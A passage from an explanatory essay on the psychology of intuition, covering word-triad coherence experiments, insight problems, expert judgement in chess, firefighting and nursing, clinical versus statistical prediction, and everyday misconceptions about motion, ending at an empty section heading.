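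The model predicts that reading a coherent triad activates its solution even in someone who isn't looking for one. Sascha Topolinski and Fritz Strack tested this in experiments that Topolinski (2009) describes in *A fluency-affect intuition model*. People read a triad and then decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised the solution word faster after its own triad than after an incoherent triad, and more slowly after a coherent triad with a different solution. They did not know that any of the words were linked. The effect disappeared in a second group, who knew about the links and searched for the common word. Topolinski and Strack suggest that testing one clue after another upset the balanced spread of activation that occurs when people simply read.

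### Ease of reading as the signal

The unconscious activation of a word doesn't by itself explain why people feel that three words are connected. Topolinski and Strack proposed that the feeling comes from ease of reading. The first two words of a coherent triad partly activate the solution, which makes the third word easier to read. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. An unexpected gain in fluency feels slightly pleasant, and a person judging coherence with nothing else to go on takes that feeling as a sign that the words belong together.

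There is evidence for each of these steps. When people had to decide whether all three items in a triad were real words, they were 57 milliseconds faster with coherent triads than with incoherent ones, even though they did not know about the links and the words in both kinds were similar in length and frequency. Electrodes on the face showed that reading coherent triads slightly activated the muscle used in smiling and relaxed the one used in frowning. People also said they liked coherent triads more. Participants in the 2009 paper *Scanning the "Fringe" of consciousness* did too, but they did not rate these triads as easier to process. So people seem to notice the pleasure but not the ease of processing that causes it.

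Topolinski and Strack then gave people a reason to disregard the feeling. They played background music and told some participants that it was known to influence emotional reactions to the words. A control group could tell coherent from incoherent triads as usual, but the participants who blamed the music for their feelings lost the ability completely. If they had been sensing the solution word directly, what they were told about the music should not have had such a large effect.

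Other experiments produced the feeling artificially. People were more likely to call a triad coherent if it appeared in higher contrast, if they had seen it before, or if its third word had flashed for 17 milliseconds beforehand. A briefly flashed smiling face also made this judgment more likely than a sad one did, and so did cheerful words. Both *fresh, holy, liquid* and *salt, drown, rain* lead to *water*, but people accepted triads like the first more readily. Topolinski and Strack even reversed the normal result by combining contrast and cheerfulness. People judged clear, cheerful triads with no connecting word to be coherent more often than faint, gloomy triads that had one.

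In one experiment, people tensed their smiling or frowning muscles while reading, and tensing the smiling muscles led them to answer "coherent" more often. This evidence is less secure, because a related and more famous finding, that holding a pen between the teeth makes cartoons seem funnier, did not replicate when 17 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016.

All these manipulations made people more willing to say "coherent", whether or not the triad was coherent, but gave them no new information about whether a connection existed. In *Semantic versus perceptual priming*, Sweklej and Balas (2024) separate willingness to see a connection from ability to detect one. Their participants saw four words, three of which had a common link, and had to pick out the odd one. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. People picked correctly 46 per cent of the time after a meaningless string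 was flashed, and 61 per cent after the solution word was flashed. The gain remained when Sweklej and Balas counted only trials on which people could offer no solution. When the flash only made the words easier to see, people became more confident but not significantly more accurate. The solution words appeared for 80 milliseconds, much longer than in Topolinski and Strack's experiment, so some participants may have glimpsed them.

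The two accounts are partly compatible, since fluency depends on an activated solution word. They differ over how much information a hunch contains. On the fluency account, a hunch is only a feeling that a connection exists. On the two-stage account, it can also lead people toward the answer, as when guesses in the clue task came closer to it, which a pleasant feeling alone could not explain. Some triads may have a simpler explanation. The words *salt*, *deep* and *foam* share the solution *sea*, but *salt* and *foam* may also be directly related, and a person could sense that relation without *sea*.

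### Mood and depression

If a mild pleasant feeling guides these judgements, mood should affect them. Remmers and Michalak (2016), in *Losing Your Gut Feelings*, review experiments in which people in a good mood judged coherence better. A bad mood made judgements worse, but only in people who said they had difficulty getting out of one. Since depression brings lasting low mood and often makes decisions difficult, Remmers and Michalak expected depressed patients to be poor at the triad task. Small early studies found that they were, including one that compared 29 patients with 27 healthy people.

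Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency*. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them after seeing the data. Thirty-five patients in a psychiatric hospital and 35 healthy people saw each triad for a second and a half and had two seconds to judge whether it was coherent. They could then type in a solution, and Remmers and colleagues dropped the triads that people had solved. Healthy people called 47 per cent of the coherent triads and 28 per cent of the incoherent ones coherent, compared with 50 and 32 per cent for the patients. If half of the triads were coherent, both groups would be right about 60 per cent of the time, much as in 1990.

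The patients therefore did as well as the healthy group in this test, though with so few people the study could have missed a moderate deficit. The data are compatible with the healthy group being up to nine percentage points better, which is about half of its advantage over guessing. In a further round of triads, printed in strong or weak contrast, the healthy group did discriminate better than the patients, so it is still unclear whether the patients have a deficit.

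The same round fits the fluency account less well, because strong contrast did not make either patients or healthy people more likely to call a triad coherent. Cheerful words did so in both groups. Many laboratories have now found the triad effect and the influence of positive words. The influence of contrast, which was the most direct evidence that ease of reading matters, is less well supported.

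### What brain scans add

Kirsten Volz and Yves von Cramon (2006) scanned people's brains while they judged whether fragmented drawings showed real objects. Drawings that people felt were coherent evoked more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that receives input from all the senses and plays a part in emotion and reward. Later work with magnetoencephalography, which measures the timing of brain activity precisely, found that this region responded before the areas of the temporal lobe that help identify objects. Volz and von Cramon thought the region does a quick initial analysis that narrows down what the object might be.

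In *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, Zander, Horr and colleagues (2015) scanned 25 students, 19 of whom provided usable data. They compared word triads whose solution the student knew with triads that felt coherent although the student could not name the solution. Brain activity in the two cases differed in degree and not in kind, which supports the idea that a hunch and a stated solution are stages of one process. The experimenters also showed the students concepts related to some incoherent triads beforehand, so that those triads would seem connected. Judgements based on this recent exposure went with reduced activity towards the back of the right side of the brain, a different pattern from the one for hunches. The results cannot rule out a sudden jump that lasts a fraction of a second, because the study had only 19 usable participants and its method averages activity over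 seconds.

The brain data also don't distinguish between the two-stage and fluency accounts. An early response fits the first impression of coherence in the two-stage account, and activity in a region that deals with reward fits the pleasant feeling in the fluency account.

In *Pathfinding*, Kotler, Mannino and colleagues (2025) base a broader theory on the view that brains evolved to control movement, which requires predicting where each move will lead. They propose that intuition is the same ability applied to problems, with the solution as the destination. In their account, a hunch is a crude signal to go on or turn back, insight shows more of the route, and analysis makes every step clear. This fits well with the triad task, in which people can often tell whether three words are connected but can't name the word that connects them.

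They also suggest how a problem might keep influencing someone who has put it aside. They picture brain activity as a ball rolling over hills and valleys, where the valleys are the states in which it tends to settle. An unsolved problem changes the landscape, so a chance clue days later can send the ball into the right valley. They propose sharp wave ripples, very brief bursts in which many cells of the hippocampus fire together, as a physical trace of intuition. Ripples replay past experiences and seem to rehearse possible future ones.

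*Pathfinding* is a theoretical paper, and its evidence about ripples comes from their role in planning, choice and creativity. A natural test would be to record ripples while people judge triads and see whether ripples are more common before correct hunches. The rest of the theory is harder to test because it draws on two very general ideas. These are the free energy principle, which holds that brains act to minimise surprise, and metastability, the tendency of brain regions to cooperate while keeping some independence. Both could probably fit either gradual or sudden intuition.

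### Does a hunch grow into an insight?

Insight is a solution that comes suddenly and feels obviously right, as mathematicians have often reported of their discoveries. If Bowers and his colleagues were right, the suddenness is misleading, because activation builds up beforehand. The evidence for this is divided, although a textbook figure about their work is titled *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*.

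Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to rate every 15 seconds how "warm" they were, meaning how close they felt to a solution. Some problems were algebra, and others were insight problems, which people usually solve suddenly. In one well-known insight problem, a prisoner has a rope half as long as he needs to climb down from his tower, so he unravels it lengthwise, ties the two halves together and escapes. On algebra, people felt warmer as they approached the answer. On the insight problems, they had little sense of getting closer until they were almost there, and their feelings did not predict whether they would succeed.

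Zander and colleagues point out that algebra has clear steps, so it is easier to judge how many remain. The experiments also differed in that Bowers and his colleagues asked whether an answer existed, while Metcalfe and Wiebe asked how near it was. A person could correctly sense that three words were linked without knowing when, or whether, she would find the link.

Insight puzzles also differ from triads in that prior knowledge can get in the way. Familiar associations lead towards a triad's answer, but the familiar meaning of "in half" leads away from the answer to the rope puzzle, so the solver has to see the rope differently. Stellan Ohlsson argued that people reach an impasse because they impose restrictions that aren't in the problem, and that insight comes when they drop one. In 1949 Wagner Dodge, the foreman of a crew fighting a wildfire in Montana, could not outrun the flames. He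 lit a new fire in the grass ahead of him and lay down in the burnt patch, where the main fire had nothing left to burn. Most of his men did not follow him and died. Dodge already knew that fire needs fuel, but he had to stop treating fire only as something to put out or run from.

Günther Knoblich and colleagues found laboratory evidence for this kind of change using matchstick sums, in which moving one stick turns a false equation into a true one. In *III = III + III*, the solver must turn the plus sign into an equals sign. People tend to treat the numbers as movable and the signs as fixed. Successful solvers hardly noticed the signs in the difficult sums at first, but began to look at them longer shortly before finding the solution.

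Outside the laboratory, insights vary more. Gary Klein and Andrea Jarosz collected accounts of insights from firefighting, management, invention and other fields. Many came without an impasse, some without an "aha", and in many cases people had felt they were getting close before they found the answer. These accounts depend on memory, and people who already know the answer can easily recall having sensed it coming.

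People can also solve word triads without a noticeable hunch. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *Intuitive Insight*, gave people triads such as *river*, *note* and *account*, whose solution is *bank*. People had to answer within eight seconds, or six in a second experiment, while holding a pattern of crosses in memory. They then had unlimited time to answer again. About two thirds of the final answers were correct, and people had already given most of those under pressure. Triads were easier when the solution was close in meaning to the clues, as *fire* is to *extinguisher*, *truck* and *camp*. People with more flexibly organised memories, judging by the animals they named in three minutes, also did better under pressure. Six seconds is long enough for a hunch to come first, so these results don't rule out the two-stage model, but deliberate search seems to contribute less to solving triads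 than many psychologists had assumed.

### How far to trust an "aha"

Solutions that come with an "aha" are usually right. Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016) asked people after each problem they solved whether the answer had come suddenly or step by step. On word triads, about 94 per cent of the sudden answers were correct, compared with about 78 per cent of the others. Sudden answers were also more accurate on anagrams and picture puzzles. One possible reason is that people working step by step can offer a half-finished answer when time runs out, while people waiting for an insight have nothing to offer. The comparison also covers only puzzles with a single short answer that can be checked against every clue. A sudden idea about a failing business can't be checked this way, and professionals' confidence is often only weakly related to their accuracy.

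People can also misattribute the feeling. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people true and false factual claims in which one word was scrambled, such as *ithlium* for *lithium*. People rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the claim was false, and the effect was strongest when solving it had given them an "aha". But the experimenters could not control who solved which anagram, and people who already found a claim plausible would have guessed its scrambled word more easily. Part of the effect may therefore come from belief leading to insight, not the reverse. The rest resembles Topolinski and Strack's results with clear print and cheerful words, where people had a real feeling but were wrong about its cause.

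## Expert judgement in firefighting, nursing and clinical psychology

Anyone who knows English well can see that *card* links *playing*, *credit* and *report*, but experts' intuitions depend on patterns that most people never learn. Psychologists first studied such intuitions closely in chess players. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. But good moves occurred to the masters early, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. De Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

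### What a chess master sees in five seconds

De Groot also let players look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory, which masters could do almost perfectly. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. On middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master put 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. In later experiments, strong players kept a small advantage even on random boards, but most of the master's advantage depends on seeing positions like those in real games.

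The players put the pieces back in bursts. Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new "chunk", a group of pieces remembered as one unit. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. About three quarters of the master's chunks were familiar patterns, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with the pieces around it. He also recalled about eight chunks to the beginner's five, although the theory predicted that everyone would hold the same number. Perhaps he grouped the chunks into larger arrangements, or filled gaps from his knowledge of how games usually go.

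The master recognised four of nine extra positions as coming from games he knew, but recalled these hardly better than the others (83 per cent against 79). So he was relying more on patterns that recur in many games than on his memory of any one game. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports Chase and Simon's estimate that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to learn them. A later computer simulation of chess memory supported a figure of about 50,000.

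Herbert Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which provides the answer. On this view, a chess master sees a strong move much as a child sees that an animal is a dog, and neither can list the cues. The definition fits the word triads less well, because people sense a connection before any answer comes to mind. It also doesn't explain what people do when the first thing they recognise turns out to be wrong.

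### A fire commander with one option

Gary Klein began studying how firefighters decide under pressure in the 1980s. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes his first interview, in which a fire chief said he didn't make decisions and only followed a protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down.

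Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They found 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At more than 80 per cent of these, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what was usual for it. Officers compared options at fewer than 12 per cent, although the researchers had expected them to compare just two when time was short. Most decisions took less than a minute.

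The researchers called their account the recognition-primed decision model, and one of their cases shows its steps. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a motorway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander recognised the problem as one of securing a victim, and the usual method came to mind, a harness that snaps on from the front. He imagined using it and saw that the crew would have to turn the woman over, because she was face down, which would endanger everyone. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He next considered a rescue strap, which had the same fault, and could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder. It fastens from behind with one buckle, so he told the crew to use it. He decided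 in less than a minute and never compared two options with each other.

A commander generally recognises the situation, thinks of one action and imagines carrying it out. If it works in his imagination, he does it. If it has a fault, he tries to modify it, and if he can't, he thinks of another. The recognition is Type 1 processing and the mental simulation is Type 2. The method finds an option that is good enough but may not be the best. The belt used in the rescue was made to fit over thick protective coats, so the slender woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it during the rescue because firefighters had stopped thinking of ropes as rescue tools.

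A commander who recognises a situation also knows what to expect next, and may notice when something else happens. One officer led his men into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. It had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he was responding to a mismatch between this fire and the house fires he knew, in which heat, noise and the effect of water go together.

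The interviewers first pressed each officer for signs of deliberate comparison, so they probably didn't talk people into describing recognition. But the officers were reporting from memory, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, often by asking what a foolish novice might have done. No one formally checked whether two people would classify the same decision alike. The researchers described how officers decided but did not measure whether they decided well. The best support for the model comes from an exception, a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week. The local crews had never met a fire on that scale, and they made more than half of their decisions by discussion or by inventing new options.

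The officers rarely thought of a particular past fire. In one exception, an officer saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Klein and colleagues concluded that memories of hundreds of fires had merged into prototypes. The officers' reports can't show this, however, because memories of separate fires could produce the same sense of what is typical, as with the dot patterns.

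### What the nurses noticed

Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. When Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked them how, they could not say at first. The researchers then used Klein's interview method, in which the nurse recounts a specific incident, the interviewer draws a timeline, and together they go through what she saw and suspected at each point. The interviews brought out a range of cues. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019) reports that 36 per cent of them, including "sick eyes", poor muscle tone and swelling, appeared in neither the medical literature nor training materials. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

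Crandall and another colleague confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a course to teach them to new staff. Textbooks later included the cues. The nurses had turned their tacit knowledge into an explicit concept of the illness, which differed from the one trainees had been learning. The experienced nurses may have become no better at spotting sick babies, since they already used the cues. New nurses gained a list of what to look for, but they still had to learn what sick eyes look like. Similarly, firefighters can teach that a roof feels spongy when a fire is burning beneath it, but every roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter.

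*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same method to study another disease of newborns, in which part of the bowel becomes infected and dies. Its early signs, such as a slightly swollen belly or undigested milk in the stomach, appear in most babies in intensive care at some time. Textbooks listed early and late signs together without distinguishing them. The nurses looked for combinations of signs. One or two early signs in the gut made them watch the baby more closely, and two or more, along with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity, usually made them call a doctor. If the belly was hard or discoloured, they called one immediately.

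Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses to describe better strategies than the five with one to three years in intensive care, but found few differences. Two years may be long enough to learn the strategies. Interviews may also be a poor way to detect a difference, because a nurse can describe a good strategy and still notice the signs too late.

None of this evidence measures how often nurses' hunches are right. People remember the baby they worried about who then fell ill, and tend to forget the ones they worried about who stayed well. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to record each hunch before the test result and count the false alarms too. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a systematic review, found 11 papers in which senior nurses described sensing that a patient was deteriorating, sometimes while the vital signs were normal. These are also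 nurses' own reports. But the interviews did show that real cues existed, and that the nurses had learned some that were not in their textbooks.

### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as students' success or patients' violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. In 2000 Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in eight, and 65 showed no difference.

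Goldberg, in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), showed one reason for this. He used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The 861 patients had been diagnosed independently. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. On new patients, the resulting formula was almost always more accurate than the psychologist it imitated.

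The likely explanation is that people are inconsistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a psychologist's usual method of weighing the scores correlates with the true diagnosis at 0.40, but because of tiredness and distraction, her actual judgements correlate with that method at only 0.75. If her lapses are random, her judgements will correlate with the diagnosis at 0.40 × 0.75, or 0.30. The formula applies her method every time and so reaches 0.40. Some of the real psychologists' departures from their formulas were useful, because they noticed meaningful combinations of scores that a weighted sum misses, but they lost more through inconsistency than they gained from this.

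*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which appeared 25 years after Meehl's book, defended even cruder formulas, in which every factor has the same weight. One of its examples was the choice of a bullet for the Denver police. The formula only combines the factors, so people still need knowledge to choose them and to decide whether each should raise or lower the score.

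Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was a psychologist in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview, and each time felt that he knew the candidate and could predict how he would do in combat. The training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman noticed that learning this did not weaken his confidence about the next candidate, and he called the feeling the illusion of validity. His later work with Amos Tversky showed that even people who had written statistics textbooks chose the wrong sample sizes when they relied on intuition.

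### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein therefore began from opposite experiences, and they spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed. They concluded that a person can develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be predictable enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A building usually gives signs before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. By contrast, if public information could show that a share was cheap, buyers would already have raised its price, so no amount of experience would teach a trader to spot cheap shares this way.

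An environment can be predictable in this sense and still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better bet wins more often, so players can learn to recognise it. In the studies that Meehl and his successors reviewed, the cues were usually weak. People find weak cues hard to detect and use them inconsistently, whereas a formula applies them consistently. Kahneman and Klein point out that the formula never won in these studies by using a strong cue that the clinicians had missed. So Meehl's results don't imply that a nurse would overlook a strong cue that she sees every week.

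It can be hard to tell in advance whether an environment is predictable. Explaining experts' poor performance by calling their environment unpredictable is circular if the poor performance is the only evidence. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term forecasts of political events were no better than those of people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein inferred that the events are too complex to forecast, though the experts might have been using the wrong cues. Formulas offer an independent check. If a formula predicts an outcome well from the same information, the environment must contain reliable cues, and experts who do badly have failed to learn them.

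The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" environments, where feedback leads people to the right conclusions, from "wicked" ones, where it leads them to the wrong ones. He gives the example of an early 20th-century hospital physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. He had plenty of practice and clear feedback, which confirmed his hunches. A similar problem can arise whenever a judgement affects the outcome it predicts. An employer who never hires people she distrusts will not find out how many would have done well.

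Professionals can also be skilled in one part of their work and unskilled in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. In 1992 James Shanteau listed occupations in which researchers had found real expertise, such as judging livestock, testing aircraft and inspecting grain, and others in which experienced people did poorly, such as stockbroking and selecting staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Even in chess, players who specialised in certain openings did much better at recalling and solving positions from those openings. Outside them, a grandmaster would play only about as well as a master.

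Confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold, because it depends largely on how well the evidence fits together. Kahneman and Klein describe Julie, a student who could read fluently at four. People asked to guess her average marks at the end of university immediately think of a high figure. But early reading is only weakly related to university marks, so the best guess is much closer to the average. People have answered an easier question, how advanced Julie was as a child, and their answer feels the same as one based on real knowledge. Adding similarly weak evidence, such as early talking, would make them more confident but not much more accurate. The people who learned artificial grammars could sometimes tell which of their answers were reliable, but they had just practised on strings that followed strict rules.

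Klein thinks some professionals know their limits. Weather forecasters and engineers often refuse to judge matters outside their field, perhaps because they get clear feedback and face consequences for their mistakes. Medical experts may also be better than novices at noticing when a case doesn't fit their expectations. In interviews about sepsis in children, experts described more hypothesis testing and more violated expectations than novices did.

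### Where Kahneman and Klein still differed

Kahneman and Klein described their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed stories of bureaucratic procedures that failed. But they also gave different practical advice in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly. Kahneman trusted experts only on problems they had dealt with many times, while Klein would listen to an executive's intuition about a fairly new problem if the executive then tested it. Klein accepted checklists for pilots but thought them less useful in ambiguous situations, because it takes expertise to judge whether the condition in each item applies. Kahneman thought checklists were most needed in uncertain situations, to restrain overconfidence.

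Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about when to use intuition. Kahneman wanted people to wait until they had gathered the facts because, for example, an early figure for the price of a company will influence every later estimate. Klein thought that first impressions help people decide which facts to gather, and that techniques for preventing errors can also prevent insights. Both liked Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why.

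ShadowBox Training, from the firm that teaches Klein's methods, defends part of his side of the argument, in which the firm has an interest. It objects that most experiments on intuitive error test students on unfamiliar problems, where they have no relevant experience. This is a fair criticism of generalising from students to fire commanders. But the statisticians Tversky and Kahneman tested were experts, and researchers have also found that irrelevant starting figures influence judgements in courtrooms and property sales.

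Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, argued that intuitive rules of thumb often succeed because they ignore information. In one experiment, American students had to say whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people, and about two thirds were right. German students did better, because most had heard only of San Diego and chose the city they recognised. Choosing the recognised city works when people hear more about larger cities, but it would fail for cities that are famous because of a disaster. Gigerenzer's "take the best" rule compares two things on the single most reliable cue and looks at the next cue only if there is a tie. In tests on 20 sets of real data, from house prices to school drop-out rates, this rule predicted new cases slightly better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together. Regression fitted the original data better,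 but part of what it fitted was chance. Gigerenzer and Meehl agree that simple methods can beat complicated ones, but Gigerenzer thought that intuition often works by a simple rule already, whereas Meehl replaced the clinician's intuition with a formula.

In 2012 Erik Dane and colleagues tested one of the two conditions, the need for experience. They asked people to judge whether designer handbags were genuine, either from a first impression or after analysing their features. First impressions did better relative to analysis among people who knew such bags well than among those who did not, as that condition would predict. The experiment did not vary how predictable the environment was, so it did not test the other condition.

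A forecasting tournament that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from 2011 tested more closely whether political events can be predicted. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, mostly less than a year ahead, and received regular scores. The best forecasters in the first year stayed ahead in later ones, which could not happen if the outcomes were unpredictable. Politics is therefore partly predictable over months, even if Tetlock's earlier experts could not foresee it over many years. These forecasters broke questions into parts, looked up how often similar events had happened, and revised their estimates frequently instead of relying on a first impression.

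## Everyday concepts of motion and their revision

Everyday experience of motion meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, because moving objects behave regularly and people drop, throw and catch things from infancy and see the result at once. Most people can catch a ball or carry a full cup upstairs, so they do have some skill. Yet many give wrong answers to simple questions about where a moving object will go.

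### Balls that go on curving

In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) showed university students a drawing of a curved metal tube, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path a ball would take after leaving it. The ball travels in a straight line because nothing pushes it sideways once it is out of the tube. More than half of the students showed a misconception on problems like this one, and many drew a path that kept curving. About half drew a curved path when the tube was a spiral. Many of the students had completed a physics course, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, published at the time.

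In another problem, a person walking at a steady pace drops a ball. When McCloskey asked students where it would go, 49 per cent said that it would fall straight down and 6 per cent that it would move backwards. Only 45 per cent knew that it keeps the walker's forward motion as it falls. A ball dropped from a height of one metre by someone walking at 1.5 metres per second lands nearly 70 centimetres further on. The belief that it falls straight down seems to come from experience. People tend to judge the ball's motion relative to the walker, and seen that way it does fall straight down. McCloskey and two colleagues argued in 1983 that people mistake this impression for the real path.

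Students who explained their curved paths often said the ball had picked up a force or "momentum" in the tube that would keep it curving until it ran out. McCloskey recognised this as the medieval theory of impetus, which the philosopher Jean Buridan developed in the fourteenth century. According to the theory, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force that keeps it moving and gradually runs out. In *Intuitive Physics*, his 1983 article for Scientific American, McCloskey points out that people held such a theory for three centuries before Newton.

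### Why one more fact is not enough

Newton's concept of force differs from impetus in several connected ways.

| Question | Impetus | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps a puck sliding over ice? | A force inside it, left by the push | Nothing, because steady motion needs no cause |
| Why does it stop? | Its impetus runs out | Friction acts on it |
| What forces act on a coin on its way up? | Gravity and the force of the throw | Gravity alone, ignoring the air |
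| How do rest and steady motion differ? | Only motion needs a force | Neither needs a force |

In Newton's second law, the net force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration. If the net force is zero, the object doesn't accelerate, but it can be moving at any speed. Someone who pushes a box across the floor at a steady speed with a force of 60 newtons is balancing 60 newtons of friction. To her, the push seems to keep the box moving, and the box stops when she stops pushing. Because there is friction almost everywhere, everyday experience fits the impetus theory quite well.

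A student could therefore learn that a ball leaves a curved tube in a straight line and still believe in impetus, by supposing that tubes supply straight rather than curved impetus. To think as Newton did, she has to stop asking what keeps things moving, and use "force" for something that acts on an object instead of something the object has. Neither change makes much sense without the other. The psychologist Andrew Shtulman (2014) similarly compares two discoveries in astronomy. Discovering Neptune added a planet, but putting the sun at the centre changed the meaning of "planet", so that it included the earth and excluded the sun.

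Students often keep their everyday concept of motion after taking a physics course. John Clement (1982) asked engineering students to draw the forces on a tossed coin while it was rising. Before their mechanics course, 88 per cent got this wrong, usually by adding an upward force from the hand. Of the students who had taken the course, more than 70 per cent also got it wrong.

### A theory, loose pieces or a simulation

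McCloskey thought that people hold a coherent but mistaken theory of motion. Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, argues that many childhood concepts belong to such theories and take part of their meaning from each other, so several must change together. This applies the account of concepts as small theories to force and weight. Two findings support it. Students who have never heard of Buridan give his answers and similar reasons for them. Ioannides and Vosniadou (2002) asked 105 Greek children what "force" meant in various situations, and could classify nearly 90 per cent of them as consistently using one of a few meanings.

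Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks people have many small pieces of knowledge that particular situations bring to mind. One piece is that more effort gives more result, and another is that motion dies away. When someone blocks the nozzle of a vacuum cleaner, the motor speeds up because it has less air to move, and its pitch rises. Most people say that it is working harder. The idea about effort is useful in other situations, so teachers should try to change when students use it rather than remove it. When diSessa and colleagues repeated the Greek interviews with American students in 2004, they found much less consistency.

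Children's answers also depend on the situation more than a single theory would suggest. Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985), in *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, asked children where a ball would land if it rolled off a table and where it would land if dropped from a moving model train. In both cases the ball is already moving forward when it starts to fall. The youngest children generally expected it to fall straight down both times. Older children were more likely to know that the ball from the table would travel forward, but they tended not to apply this to the train. Adults can be inconsistent too. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) found that people do better when asked about water leaving a curved hose than about a ball leaving a curved tube.

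Children do not start out believing that a ball leaving a curved tube will keep curving. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, asked children between 4 and 12 and college students to predict the ball's path. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while school-aged children made more errors. Perhaps the school-aged children had noticed that things tend to keep moving as they were, and applied this to the curve as well as to the speed.

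Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people predict what will happen by running rough simulations with approximately correct physics, and that their errors come from uncertainty about where things are and what forces act on them. Suppose a stable block's centre lies inside the edge of its support by a tenth of the block's width. If a person's estimate of its position is typically off by a fifth of its width, the block will topple in about 31 per cent of her simulations, and she will feel fairly sure but not certain that it is safe. Battaglia and colleagues showed people towers of blocks and asked how likely each was to fall. The judgements correlated at 0.92 with those of a simulation that included this uncertainty, and less well with those of one that used the exact positions.

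Smith, Battaglia and Vul argue in *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* that people's intuitions vary with the task, not with the physical principle. This would explain why people can act correctly on something they describe wrongly. For example, a person may draw an absurd path for a swinging ball whose string has been cut, yet be good at placing a bucket to catch it. Drawing and explaining may rely on slower, more deliberate knowledge than catching does.

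Some errors are hard to explain by noise, however. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found that people sometimes rate two physical events together as more likely than one of them alone. No set of simulations can give that answer, because each event happens in every simulation where both do. The blog post *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes other experiments, in which people watched a moving object vanish and then had to recall where it had been. They remembered it as further along than it was, on a path that fitted impetus better than Newton's laws. Simulation seems to best explain skilled action, while loose pieces of knowledge seem to best explain why the wording of a question matters so much. The coherent impetus theory may partly be something people put together when an interviewer asks them for reasons.

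### How a learner reaches a concept she cannot yet express

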